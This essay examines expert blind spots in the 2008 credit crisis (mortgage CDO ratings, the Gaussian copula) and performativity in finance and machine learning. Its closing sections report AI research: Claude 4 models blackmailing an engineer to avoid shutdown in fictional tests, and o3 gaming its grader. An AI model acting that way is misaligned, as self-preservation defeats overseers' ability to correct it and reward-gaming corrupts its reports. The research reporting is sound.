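Most of the dangers that alignment researchers worry about have not happened yet, so it is hard to say which ones they are missing. In the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008, the losses have already happened. The specialists who misjudged the risk beforehand had strong technical training, and some of them had a formula for the kind of risk that caused those losses.

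In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion. The largest category, $290 billion, came from a type of security little known outside finance. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2011) examines how experts came to judge it safe, using 87 interviews, 29 of them conducted before the crisis, as well as trade magazines, textbooks and the rating agencies' technical reports.

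### Securities made from other securities

To create a mortgage-backed security, a bank sets up a separate company that buys a pool of home loans and pays for them by selling investors claims on the borrowers' repayments. The claims come in layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the first losses, and each higher tranche loses money only after the one below it has nothing left. Investors in the lower tranches earn more interest because they take more risk.

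Rating agencies grade each tranche from AAA, which means almost no risk of default, down through AA, A and BBB to the speculative grades. Many investment funds are not allowed to buy anything below a minimum grade. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) describes a security built from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. The AAA tranche makes up 81% of it, AA 11%, A 4%, BBB 3% and the lowest tranche 1%.

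A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, has the same structure, but the first CDOs held companies' debts instead of mortgages. In the late 1990s banks also began building CDOs from tranches of mortgage securities. A bank might buy the BBB tranches of a hundred mortgage securities, put them in a new pool, and divide that pool into tranches. About 76% of the new mortgage CDO would get an AAA rating, although every tranche in the pool was rated BBB.

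Suppose the mortgages in one pool lose 4% of their value. The lowest tranche takes the first 1% and the BBB tranche takes the other 3%, so both end up worthless, while the remaining 96% of the security loses nothing. If this happens in three or four of the hundred pools, the lowest tranche of the mortgage CDO absorbs the loss. But if it happens in all hundred, the CDO owns nothing of value and even its AAA investors lose everything. (Real securities had extra cushions, so it took bigger losses to wipe out these tranches.) The safety of the CDO depends on whether the pools lose value at the same time.

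Stacking securities in this way also magnifies small mistakes. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) gives figures for a tranche that fails if at least ten of 100 mortgages default. If each mortgage has a 5% chance of default, independently of the others, the tranche fails 2.82% of the time, and a CDO tranche built the same way from 100 such tranches fails 0.05% of the time. If the true chance is 6%, those figures rise to 7.75% and 24.7%. The economists Coval, Jurek and Stafford conclude that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and of how much defaults would cluster.

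### What each group had learned to watch

Investors in mortgage securities had learned to worry mainly that borrowers would repay too early. After the Great Depression, the US government promoted fixed-rate mortgages that borrowers could repay at any time without penalty. From 1970, government-backed bodies guaranteed investors against default on securities made from these loans, so investors had little reason to study default. But when interest rates fell, borrowers took out cheaper loans to pay off the old ones, and an investor who had been earning 5.5% might have to reinvest at 4.5%.

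This habit of attention continued after banks began selling mortgage securities without a government guarantee. The valuation section of a 2007 textbook covered almost nothing but early repayment and interest rates. Investors even paid extra for loans to people who had not proved their income, because these borrowers were slower to refinance, though they were also more likely to default. Merton's point about officials applies here because the habit had been sound until circumstances changed.

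The agencies' mortgage analysts did study default. Analysts at Standard & Poor's, for example, asked whether an AAA tranche would survive a slump as bad as the Great Depression. If 10% of ordinary mortgages would default in such a slump, they might assume that 40% of a pool of riskier loans would, and the tranche had to withstand that default rate. Their method had almost no explicit term for correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together, but it accounted for correlation indirectly because the imagined slump hit all the loans at once.

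CDO analysts, by contrast, had always concentrated on default, because companies can rarely repay their loans early without a penalty. From the late 1990s they also adopted methods from specialists in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. Many of these modellers had doctorates in mathematics, physics or engineering. They treated correlation as a number to put into an equation, and the older rules of thumb began to look out of date. A mortgage specialist complained to MacKenzie that the modellers had "never gone out to collect any money".

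### A formula that depends on one number

The CDO analysts' main tool was the Gaussian copula. A copula combines separate probabilities, such as each company's chance of default, into the probability that several companies default together. A Gaussian copula does this with the bell-shaped normal distribution. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace its history through 114 interviews. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed the first such model in finance between 1987 and 1991. David Li later extended the model with a method that actuaries had used to study "broken heart" syndrome, the raised risk of death after a spouse dies.

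Vasicek's simplest version describes a very large pool of similar loans, each with probability *p* of default. A number *M*, drawn from the standard normal distribution, represents the state of the economy. Each borrower's fortunes depend partly on *M* and partly on individual luck, and the correlation ρ sets the balance between them. The share of loans that default is

$$D(M)=\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

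Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If *p* is 5%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is −1.645. In the worst 1% of outcomes, *M* is −2.326 or lower. With a correlation of 0.3, the default rate at that boundary is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-1.645+0.548\times 2.326}{0.837}\right)=\Phi(-0.44)=0.33$$

So in the worst 1% of outcomes, at least 33% of the loans default. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure is 17%. The table shows these results and those for two higher correlations, along with how often more than 35% of the pool would default.

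| Correlation | Minimum default rate in the worst 1% of outcomes | Chance that more than 35% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | below 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 5.0% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row. But a tranche that loses money only if more than 35% of the pool defaults has almost no chance of loss at a correlation of 0.1. At 0.8, its chance of loss is 5.0%, the same as that of any single loan in the pool, so its investors gain no safety from the pooling.

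Nobody could observe the correlation directly. In the banks' models, it was between the market values of companies' assets, which don't appear on any balance sheet. Banks used the correlation between share prices instead, although one textbook conceded that this had "no theoretical justification". Tranches of mortgage securities had no share prices and had rarely defaulted, so past defaults were little help. Until February 2007, there were also no market prices that reflected traders' estimates of the correlation.

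The agencies therefore relied heavily on judgement and precedent. Standard & Poor's set the correlation between two securities backed by the same type of loan at 0.3, the value it already used for two companies in the same industry. It had chosen that value for companies partly because it gave ratings similar to those from its previous method. Moody's used a similar value. Fitch, the third large agency, used 0.55 for subprime securities, but its model worked differently and its ratings may have been no stricter. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would have made it uneconomic to build CDOs from BBB tranches.

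### Diversification counted twice

The agencies rated mortgage CDOs in two stages. Their mortgage groups rated the original securities, and their CDO groups then rated the CDOs built from them. The CDO groups took the mortgage groups' ratings as given and treated mortgage CDOs largely as another version of products they already knew. Neither group analysed mortgage CDOs as a new kind of security.

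A company can fail because of a bad product or a dishonest boss, and an investor can reduce that risk by holding many companies' debts. Mortgage pools already held loans from all over the United States, so most local risks had averaged out. The main remaining risk, such as a national fall in house prices, was shared by all the pools, so combining a hundred of them did little to reduce it. In MacKenzie's account, the rating agencies counted the benefit of diversification twice, once within each pool and again across pools.

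Vasicek's formula can express this problem. In a very large pool, once *p* and ρ are fixed, the default rate depends only on *M*. If a hundred identical pools depend on the same *M*, their BBB tranches either all survive or all fail. In about 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency did a similar calculation out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's model to the mortgages themselves, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, and recorded how often BBB tranches from different pools failed together. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between the tranches.

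The CDO groups had a term for the shared risk but neglected to examine the mortgages to find its value. The mortgage groups' method lacked an explicit term for correlation, but that omission did less harm. By July 2009, only 0.10% of the AAA tranches of subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted, compared with 56% of the BBB tranches. MacKenzie thinks that applying the mortgage analysts' stress test to every loan beneath a mortgage CDO would probably have ruled out a large AAA tranche. The obstacle was partly practical, because his interviewees doubted that computers could handle the whole calculation.

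Estimates other than correlation were also wrong. Standard & Poor's software gave a BBB tranche about a 0.5% chance of defaulting within three years, far below the 56% that defaulted. A single crisis cannot show how wrong that probability was, because if securities tend to fail together, hardly any will default in most years and a great many will default in a bad one. Falling house prices, unemployment and careless lending also contributed to the defaults.

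Agencies rated CDO-squareds, which are CDOs built from tranches of corporate CDOs, differently from CDOs of mortgage-backed securities. One group at each agency handled both layers, so it merged the underlying debts and analysed them as a single pool. This counted diversification only once and made CDO-squareds less profitable to build, and the market for them stayed much smaller. The difference suggests the division of labour mattered, although merging lists of companies is much easier than merging all the mortgages beneath a hundred securities.

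This evidence fits organisational routine better than trained incapacity. The specialists used their ordinary training to find the correlation of 0.8, and their silence afterwards was closer to disregarding it than to failing to see it. They took it no further because another team was responsible for mortgage CDOs and because they thought their method too simple to write up.

### Fees, costs and bonuses

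The banks that created these securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business to a more generous agency. Emails that a US Senate subcommittee released in 2010 show pressure over market share and some private doubts about ratings. If this explanation is right, the agencies could see the danger but had commercial reasons to ignore it.

MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the fees. When Standard & Poor's chose the correlation of 0.3 in 2001, it looked cautious. One estimate from 1995 to 2002 put the correlation between losses on pairs of mortgage pools at 0.06, and critics of the agency's model attacked a different assumption. Subprime securities then made up only 30% to 40% of a typical mortgage CDO, but by 2004 their share was often three-quarters or more. Even if fees don't explain why Standard & Poor's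 chose 0.3, they may help explain why the agencies did not revisit it.

The pursuit of profit also displaced some of the people best able to notice trouble. The traditional buyers of BBB tranches would be among the first to take losses, so they often examined the records of individual loans and could demand changes before they bought. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of newly issued BBB tranches backed by subprime loans. CDO managers often had less than a day for checks that had taken earlier buyers up to a week, and they needed to buy something to earn their fees.

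Hardie and MacKenzie add that a proper analysis would have cost more than the securities paid. In its 2007 annual report, Deutsche Bank recorded earnings of €6 million on €6.3 billion of commitments to similar investments, or about 0.1%. Investors on such margins could not afford much analysis, so they neglected the risk for reasons that had little to do with their training. Hardie and MacKenzie also point out that the banks lost heavily on AAA tranches of CDOs they had built themselves, so they were not simply deceiving less informed customers. Citigroup wrote off $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, and Merrill Lynch $26 billion.

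The banks' own modellers provide the clearest example of disregard. In a companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears report that five modellers gave them an opinion of the Gaussian copula before the crisis, four of them negative. The modellers complained that they had to use different correlations for different tranches of the same pool to match market prices, when each pool should have only one. Some also objected that the copula, unlike the standard model of option prices, did not derive a price from the cost of cancelling out a trade's risk.

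Modellers kept using the copula because their banks' procedures depended on it. Traders wanted the expected profit from a ten-year deal to count towards this year's bonus. They needed a valuation that accountants would accept, and accountants trusted the model that everyone else used. Risk controllers used the same model to decide whether a trade was safe, and traders at different banks used it to compare prices. A modeller with a better formula could have lost money for years while the rest of the market priced trades the old way, so teaching modellers more about the copula's faults would have changed little.

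But most of these sceptics worked on company debt, where the losses were large but did not threaten their banks' survival. The faults they knew about were also different from the one that mattered most in mortgage CDOs. Their scepticism is therefore good evidence that experts will use a model they distrust, but it does little to show that they foresaw the larger disaster.

Other people exploited the ratings deliberately. Two interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-paying pools that would still produce large AAA tranches. The highest-paying securities are generally those that investors consider riskiest. An analyst at one agency told investors that a complex product with a rival's AAA rating deserved only BBB. The investors agreed but were still glad of the AAA, because regulators let them hold less capital against a product with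 that rating.

### Traders who bet against mortgages and lost

Some traders who expected the mortgage market to collapse still lost billions when it did, which greed cannot easily explain. In 2006 a group at Morgan Stanley bought protection on $2 billion of BBB tranches of mortgage securities, through contracts that work like insurance against default. To cover the expensive premiums, the group sold protection on at least $16 billion of AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs, which paid much less per dollar insured but seemed far safer.

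Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranche that the group was betting against. If many BBB tranches failed together, the AAA tranches above them would fail too, and the group would owe far more than it collected. The group lost $9 billion. Other banks made the same misjudgement. Merrill Lynch refused to sell the group $2 billion of similar tranches because they were $800,000 a year apart on price, a difference that would have seemed trivial to Merrill's traders if they had seen any real danger of default.

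MacKenzie argues that a trader from the corporate side of Morgan Stanley would have recognised the trade at once as a huge bet on correlation, and that the bank would not have allowed its corporate traders to make it. If so, two kinds of expert at the same bank would have seen the same trade differently. That fits the idea of a blind spot, but the mortgage traders may simply never have learned to think about correlation, which is different from having a skill that kept them from seeing the risk. MacKenzie considers it more likely that they just trusted the AAA rating.

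Before the crisis, mortgage specialists often knew that fraud was growing and lending standards were falling, and CDO specialists knew how much their ratings depended on correlation. MacKenzie found very few people who had connected the two. Goldman Sachs may have been an exception. In about 2006 it began to model mortgage CDOs starting from the underlying securities, which gave more pessimistic results than the usual method, and late that year it decided to sell or hedge its mortgage positions. MacKenzie could not establish whether the model influenced the decision. If it did, applying mathematics to both the mortgage securities and the CDOs helped the bank see the shared risk.

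### What the Federal Reserve failed to connect

Officials who had no CDOs to sell also missed the danger. *Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) analyses transcripts of meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. It uses topic modelling, a statistical method that identifies the subjects people discuss by finding groups of words that tend to occur together.

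An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, reports that the committee discussed the housing market, subprime lending and the securities built from the loans separately, without connecting them. Even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, its members showed surprisingly little awareness that a serious economic crisis was under way. Fligstein and colleagues attribute this largely to macroeconomic theory, the committee's main framework for understanding the economy.

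The transcripts show that the committee failed to connect the events, but they can't show that macroeconomics was the cause. Testing that would require comparing it with a similar committee whose members had different training. According to press coverage reproduced by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, Fligstein saw the problem as cultural, with one kind of official becoming increasingly dominant. If he is right, appointing a wider mix of people might help more than changing what economists learn.

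Stephen Golub, Ayse Kaya and Michael Reay place more weight on the Federal Reserve's routines. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they report that very few of the Fed's public documents discussed risks to the financial system as a whole, before or even after the crisis. Between 1998 and 2008, only 12 of 14,253 documents mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had alarmed the markets. A few documents, including a 2005 speech by the chairman, Alan Greenspan, did identify some of the growing problems, but the concern did not last.

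Greenspan, the chairman, described some of the problems in a speech, so economists at the Federal Reserve were able to state them, which suggests neglect. But the committee's formal models may still have had no term for what he described, which would be an omission. A count of words in transcripts cannot distinguish neglect from omission. A researcher would have to examine the models and find out whether anyone had tried to add the missing connections.

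## When using a theory changes what it describes

The rating agencies' models treated the mortgage market as independent of the ratings, but high ratings changed the market by helping CDOs replace the investors who used to examine individual loans. This is another example of performativity, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. It makes it harder to judge a theory by how well it fits the facts, because the theory may have helped produce them.

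### From promises to prices

The word "performative" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In a 1956 BBC radio talk, he used it for utterances that people make to do something rather than report it. A bride who says "I do" at her wedding is entering into a marriage, not describing one. Such an utterance can misfire. If the groom already has a wife, saying "I do" does not marry the couple.

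The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, which he said "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". In an unusually direct example, a group of Chilean economists who had trained under Milton Friedman and his colleagues at the University of Chicago set about rebuilding Chile's economy under General Pinochet, using the free-market ideas they had studied.

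Callon's phrase covers several claims, which MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, separates:

- **Generic performativity:** people such as traders or regulators use the theory in their work.
- **Effective performativity:** their use of it makes a difference to what happens.
- **Barnesian performativity:** their use of it makes the world more like the theory.
- **Counterperformativity:** their use of it makes the world less like the theory.

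Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity are both special cases of effective performativity. MacKenzie named the first after Barry Barnes, a sociologist who studied beliefs that make themselves true. For example, a banknote is money because people treat it as money. Every financial model fits imperfectly, as MacKenzie and the literary theorist Bamford point out in New Left Review, but in counterperformativity, using the model undermines its assumptions.

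MacKenzie had two reasons for not simply calling all this self-fulfilling prophecy. A prophecy works by changing what people believe, but a model built into software or accounting rules can affect a market even if its users distrust it, as many bank modellers distrusted the Gaussian copula. The term also suggests that the belief was false or arbitrary to begin with, which he did not want to imply about financial theory.

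Researchers can establish generic performativity by watching what traders do. Effective performativity is much harder to establish because it requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had used the theory. Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, for instance, have suggested that the celebrated use of game theory in US radio frequency auctions made little difference to the results.

### The option formula before and after 1987

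MacKenzie's main example is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their formula in 1973, the year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. Robert C. Merton, an economist and the son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, derived the same equation in a different way.

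In a simplified case, suppose a share costs 100 and next month will be worth either 120 or 80. An option to buy it for 100 will then be worth either 20 or nothing. A trader can get the same result without the option by borrowing 40, adding 10 of her own, and buying half a share for 50. If the share rises, her half is worth 60, and she has 20 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her half is worth 40, which just repays the loan. Since this trade costs her 10, the option should cost 10 too. If somebody offers her 12 for an option, she can sell it, put 10 toward the matching half share, and keep 2 whatever happens.

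Black, Scholes and Merton extended this reasoning to a share whose price moves continuously, so that the trader has to keep adjusting how much she holds. The price of the option is

$$C=S\,\Phi(d_1)-Ke^{-rT}\,\Phi(d_2)$$

$$d_1=\frac{\ln(S/K)+(r+\sigma^2/2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}},\qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here *S* is the share price, *K* the price at which the owner may buy, *r* the interest rate, *T* the time left, and Φ the same bell-curve function as in Vasicek's formula. Φ(*d*₁) is the fraction of a share to hold, and the second term is the loan. The formula assumes that trading is free and does not move prices, and that changes in the share price follow a bell curve. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share price varies and is the one input that nobody can observe directly. If the share in the simple case could only reach 110 or 90, the option would be worth 5 instead of 10.

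When the formula first appeared, it matched market prices only approximately, but the match improved quickly during the 1970s. Mark Rubinstein, an economist who had traded options himself, tested the formula against Chicago prices from 1976 to 1978 and found a good fit by the standards of social science. The fit was even better for options on share indices, which arrived in the early 1980s.

MacKenzie thinks the formula helped bring this about. Traders used it to find relatively expensive options to sell and relatively cheap ones to buy, which pushed prices towards the values it gave. Rubinstein tested for the same discrepancies that these traders were removing. Market conditions also gradually moved closer to the formula's assumptions.

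Measuring the fit takes some judgement. In one case, options on the camera company Polaroid traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50, so Rubinstein had to work with averages. He also left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day because he considered prices at those times artificial. This was sensible, but those periods were often the most frantic, and so the most like a panic.

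On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 index of US shares fell about 20%. Futures on the index, which are contracts to buy or sell it later, fell 29%. If volatility is 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3%. The fall in futures was more than twenty times that size, which is practically impossible under a bell curve.

One suspected cause was itself an application of option theory. Many investment funds had bought "portfolio insurance", which was meant to keep the value of their shares above a set floor. A fund would sell shares or futures as prices dropped, to imitate an option that pays out when the market falls without buying one. This can work for a single fund, but if many funds sell at once, their sales push prices down further, and under the same rule they must all sell more. A strategy that works for one user can fail when everybody uses it, as with the ten AIs that shared a resource.

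If that happened, it was counterperformativity, because a technique derived from the theory helped cause an event that was almost impossible under the theory. But MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance worsened the crash.

The change in option prices is much better established. Traders can put an option's market price into the formula and calculate the volatility it implies. If the formula were right, all options on the same index with the same expiry date would imply the same volatility. Since the crash, options that pay out after a steep fall have implied a higher volatility than the others, which means they cost more than they would under the formula. Economists call this pattern the volatility skew, and it had not faded when MacKenzie was writing, nearly twenty years after the crash.

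### Did the formula make itself true?

According to MacKenzie, the market abandoned Black–Scholes prices in 1987 and never went back to them. This is his reply to the view that the formula was simply the correct way to price options and that traders took a few years to learn it.

He also rejects the opposite view, that any formula would have come true if enough prestigious economists had endorsed it. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price. The option worth 10 in the simple case would sell for 20, and anyone could sell one, spend 10 on the matching half share, and keep the other 10 without risk. Buyers would steadily lose money and stop trusting the formula. So the formula had to be roughly right for traders to keep using it, and their use may then have made it more accurate.

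Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the model never became self-fulfilling and that the crash proves financial markets never fitted the theory behind it. MacKenzie and Brisset may both be right, because the theory covers both option prices and share price movements. Traders can bring option prices into line with the theory by using its formula, but this cannot make share price movements follow a bell curve, as the theory assumes they do. If so, a decade of option prices that fit the formula gave no sign that the assumption about shares was wrong.

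Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects to the word "performativity". To say "I promise" is to make a promise, but nobody changes the price of an option by reciting a formula. People have to learn the formula, trust it and trade on it, so its influence on the market is causal. Austin himself distinguished making a threat, which a speaker does in saying he will shoot somebody, from alarming the listener, which is a further effect. Mäki sets aside the evidence about markets, so his objection doesn't show that MacKenzie is wrong about prices. But a causal claim like MacKenzie's requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and the history of one market can't supply it.

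Financial economists had also learned not to worry about a model's assumptions. In an influential 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by the accuracy of its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. Merton Miller, who won a Nobel prize for his work on finance, told MacKenzie that people at Chicago took this for granted: "Of course you don't worry about the assumptions." The rule is reasonable for a theory that cannot affect what it predicts. But option traders were using the theory to set the prices that economists tested it against, so a good fit was weaker evidence for the theory than it seemed.

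This is some evidence that training can lead people to neglect a danger, since anyone could have examined the assumption about share prices. But the training did not affect everyone in the same way. Paul Samuelson, one of the most mathematical economists of his time, insisted that factual inaccuracy is always a fault in a theory. In the 1960s the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had proposed a model of prices in which huge sudden changes are much more likely. Economists were interested at first, but many then resisted it, partly because it would have made their standard statistical methods unusable.

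### Forecasts that change the outcome

Computer scientists now have a mathematical treatment of the same problem. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They observed that policy researchers had studied such effects thoroughly, but researchers in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, had neglected them.

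The usual framework assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution *P*. In the new one, the distribution *D*(θ) depends on the parameters θ of the model that people are using. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) applies the definition to neural networks. In simplified notation, it is

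$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Bank runs are the classic case of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which Robert K. Merton analysed in 1948. Suppose a newspaper publishes a weekly forecast of how many thousand customers will take their savings out of a shaky bank. Ten thousand would do so anyway, and every two withdrawals that the newspaper predicts frighten one more customer into making one. If the forecast is *f*, the outcome is

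$$y=10+0.5f$$

The newspaper first forecasts that no customers will withdraw their savings, and 10,000 do. It then forecasts 10,000, and 15,000 withdraw. When it forecasts 15,000, 17,500 withdraw. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the latest outcome, both settle at 20,000. The forecast is then exactly right every week, but it has doubled the number of withdrawals, because only 10,000 customers would have withdrawn without it. A reader who checks only the forecast's accuracy will miss this effect.

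Refitting doesn't always settle down. Suppose a traffic service predicts how many hundred cars will cross a bridge each morning, and drivers stay away if it predicts a crowd:

$$y=50-1.5f$$

A forecast of 20 would be exactly right. But if the service starts at 18 and uses each outcome as its next forecast, the outcomes are 23, 15.5, 26.75 and 9.875. Each error is one and a half times as large as the last, and the swings grow until the bridge is either empty or full. In general, if the outcome is *a* + *bf*, where *f* is the forecast, each refit multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by *b*, so the forecasts settle only if *b* lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove more general conditions under which retraining leads to a stable model.

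Other methods can work when reactions are stronger. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a recent theorem by Farina and Perdomo. It shows that, for a wide class of gradual learning methods, a mixture of the models they produce becomes stable however strongly the world reacts. These methods may have to try out a great many models first, though. The traffic service could use a simple method of this kind by forecasting the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. Its forecasts would then be 18, 23, 19.25, 19.88 and 19.95, approaching 20.

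Stability is still only a kind of accuracy. The newspaper's forecast of 20 is stable and has no error, even on the data it brings about, because the loss function has no term for what happens to the bank. The new mathematics accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome, but users still have to add a term for whether that effect is harmful.

This can lead to deaths in medicine, where doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with good prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients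 it would have helped.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive with or without treatment, while 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 30% without. Once fast-growing tumours are no longer treated, that group's survival rate falls from 50% to 30%, while the other group's stays at 70%. The model now separates likely survivors from the rest better than before, because some of the patients it predicted would do badly have died for lack of treatment.

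The centre might still notice that the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survive. But if it follows the common advice to update a model when its accuracy slips, the new version will predict 30%, and the remaining sign of harm will disappear. A model can also lose accuracy because using it helps patients. If doctors give an effective drug to people whom a model identifies as likely to have heart attacks, fewer of them will have one than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, and so was no use for deciding on treatment.

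### When warnings become training data

Language models learn about AI from text that includes film plot summaries, news reports, and researchers' own descriptions of how AI systems might deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from this text that AIs behave badly, it may behave badly when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. *consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that publishing a description of an AI danger may make that danger more likely. *frontier ai shops should be filtering and generating ai* proposes that AI companies remove much of the AI safety discussion from their training data and add stories of cooperation.

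Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI removed, using a filter that flagged about 9% of the main training data. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

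The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

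| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The idea that warnings are self-fulfilling has the weakest support. The added documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned actions by six points on questions that resembled the documents, but did not raise it on other questions. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model into a helpful assistant. Afterwards, the model trained on the added documents chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned what it looks like. However, adding such documents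 only near the end of the first stage of training left a lasting increase in misaligned actions in some cases.

Removing text about AI had a bigger effect, but the filter took out hopeful and neutral discussion as well as frightening stories, so we can't tell how much the frightening stories contributed. Adding good examples had the largest effect by far. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Many of the examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it. This counts against a policy of silence, since developers can apparently get most of the benefit while still describing the dangers.

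Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each version. Their models were also small by current standards, and chose between two written options rather than taking actions.

No exact replication seems to have appeared, but Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used some of the same documents about misaligned AI for a different experiment in *Social Priors*. They further trained a larger existing model, Qwen3-32B, on these documents and placed copies of it in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake and decide each month how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to a limit. When all five agents were copies of the original model, the fish lasted a full year in all five runs. When all five had been trained on the documents, they exhausted the fish in all 15 runs. When only one had this training, the fish lasted the year in five of 15 runs.

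Some of that damage may have come from the extra training itself, regardless of the documents' content. Even when all five agents in a group were trained on documents about kind and helpful people, only six of 15 groups lasted. But when one such agent joined four original agents, 14 of 15 groups lasted, which suggests that the content did matter.

The study mainly tested the effect of training text about people who use AI. A version of the model trained on invented reports that people mostly use AI to exploit others attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. The model's beliefs about its users shifted even when such reports made up only 1% of its training text. AI companies regularly publish reports of fraud and other misuse, which can end up in the training data of later models. Someone who worries only about stories of evil machines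 would not filter those reports out.

Researchers also disagree about when in training such text has to appear. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples in the last 1% of the first stage of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, against 13.2%). In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections about values into about a tenth of the training documents. Their larger models, with 3 billion parameters, made misaligned choices in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often when the reflections were included from the start rather than only near the end. Late reflections were still enough to make models resist tricks meant to extract harmful answers. The two teams used different texts and tests, so both results may be correct.

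Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied the idea to systems that people use. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the models' safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs earlier, most likely from science fiction. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

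These results show that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that stories caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it.

### Are AI systems coming to fit the theory?

Reinforcement learning theory describes agents that maximise reward. Developers who think in those terms train their models with rewards, and in the o3 experiments, more of this training made a model act increasingly on what it believed its grader wanted. The theory may therefore describe recent models better than earlier ones partly because developers built them with it in mind, which would be Barnesian performativity. But developers also use reinforcement learning because it makes models better at their tasks, and they might have adopted it without any theory of reward-maximising agents. The theory's influence is hard to measure because there is no AI industry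 that developed without it to compare with.

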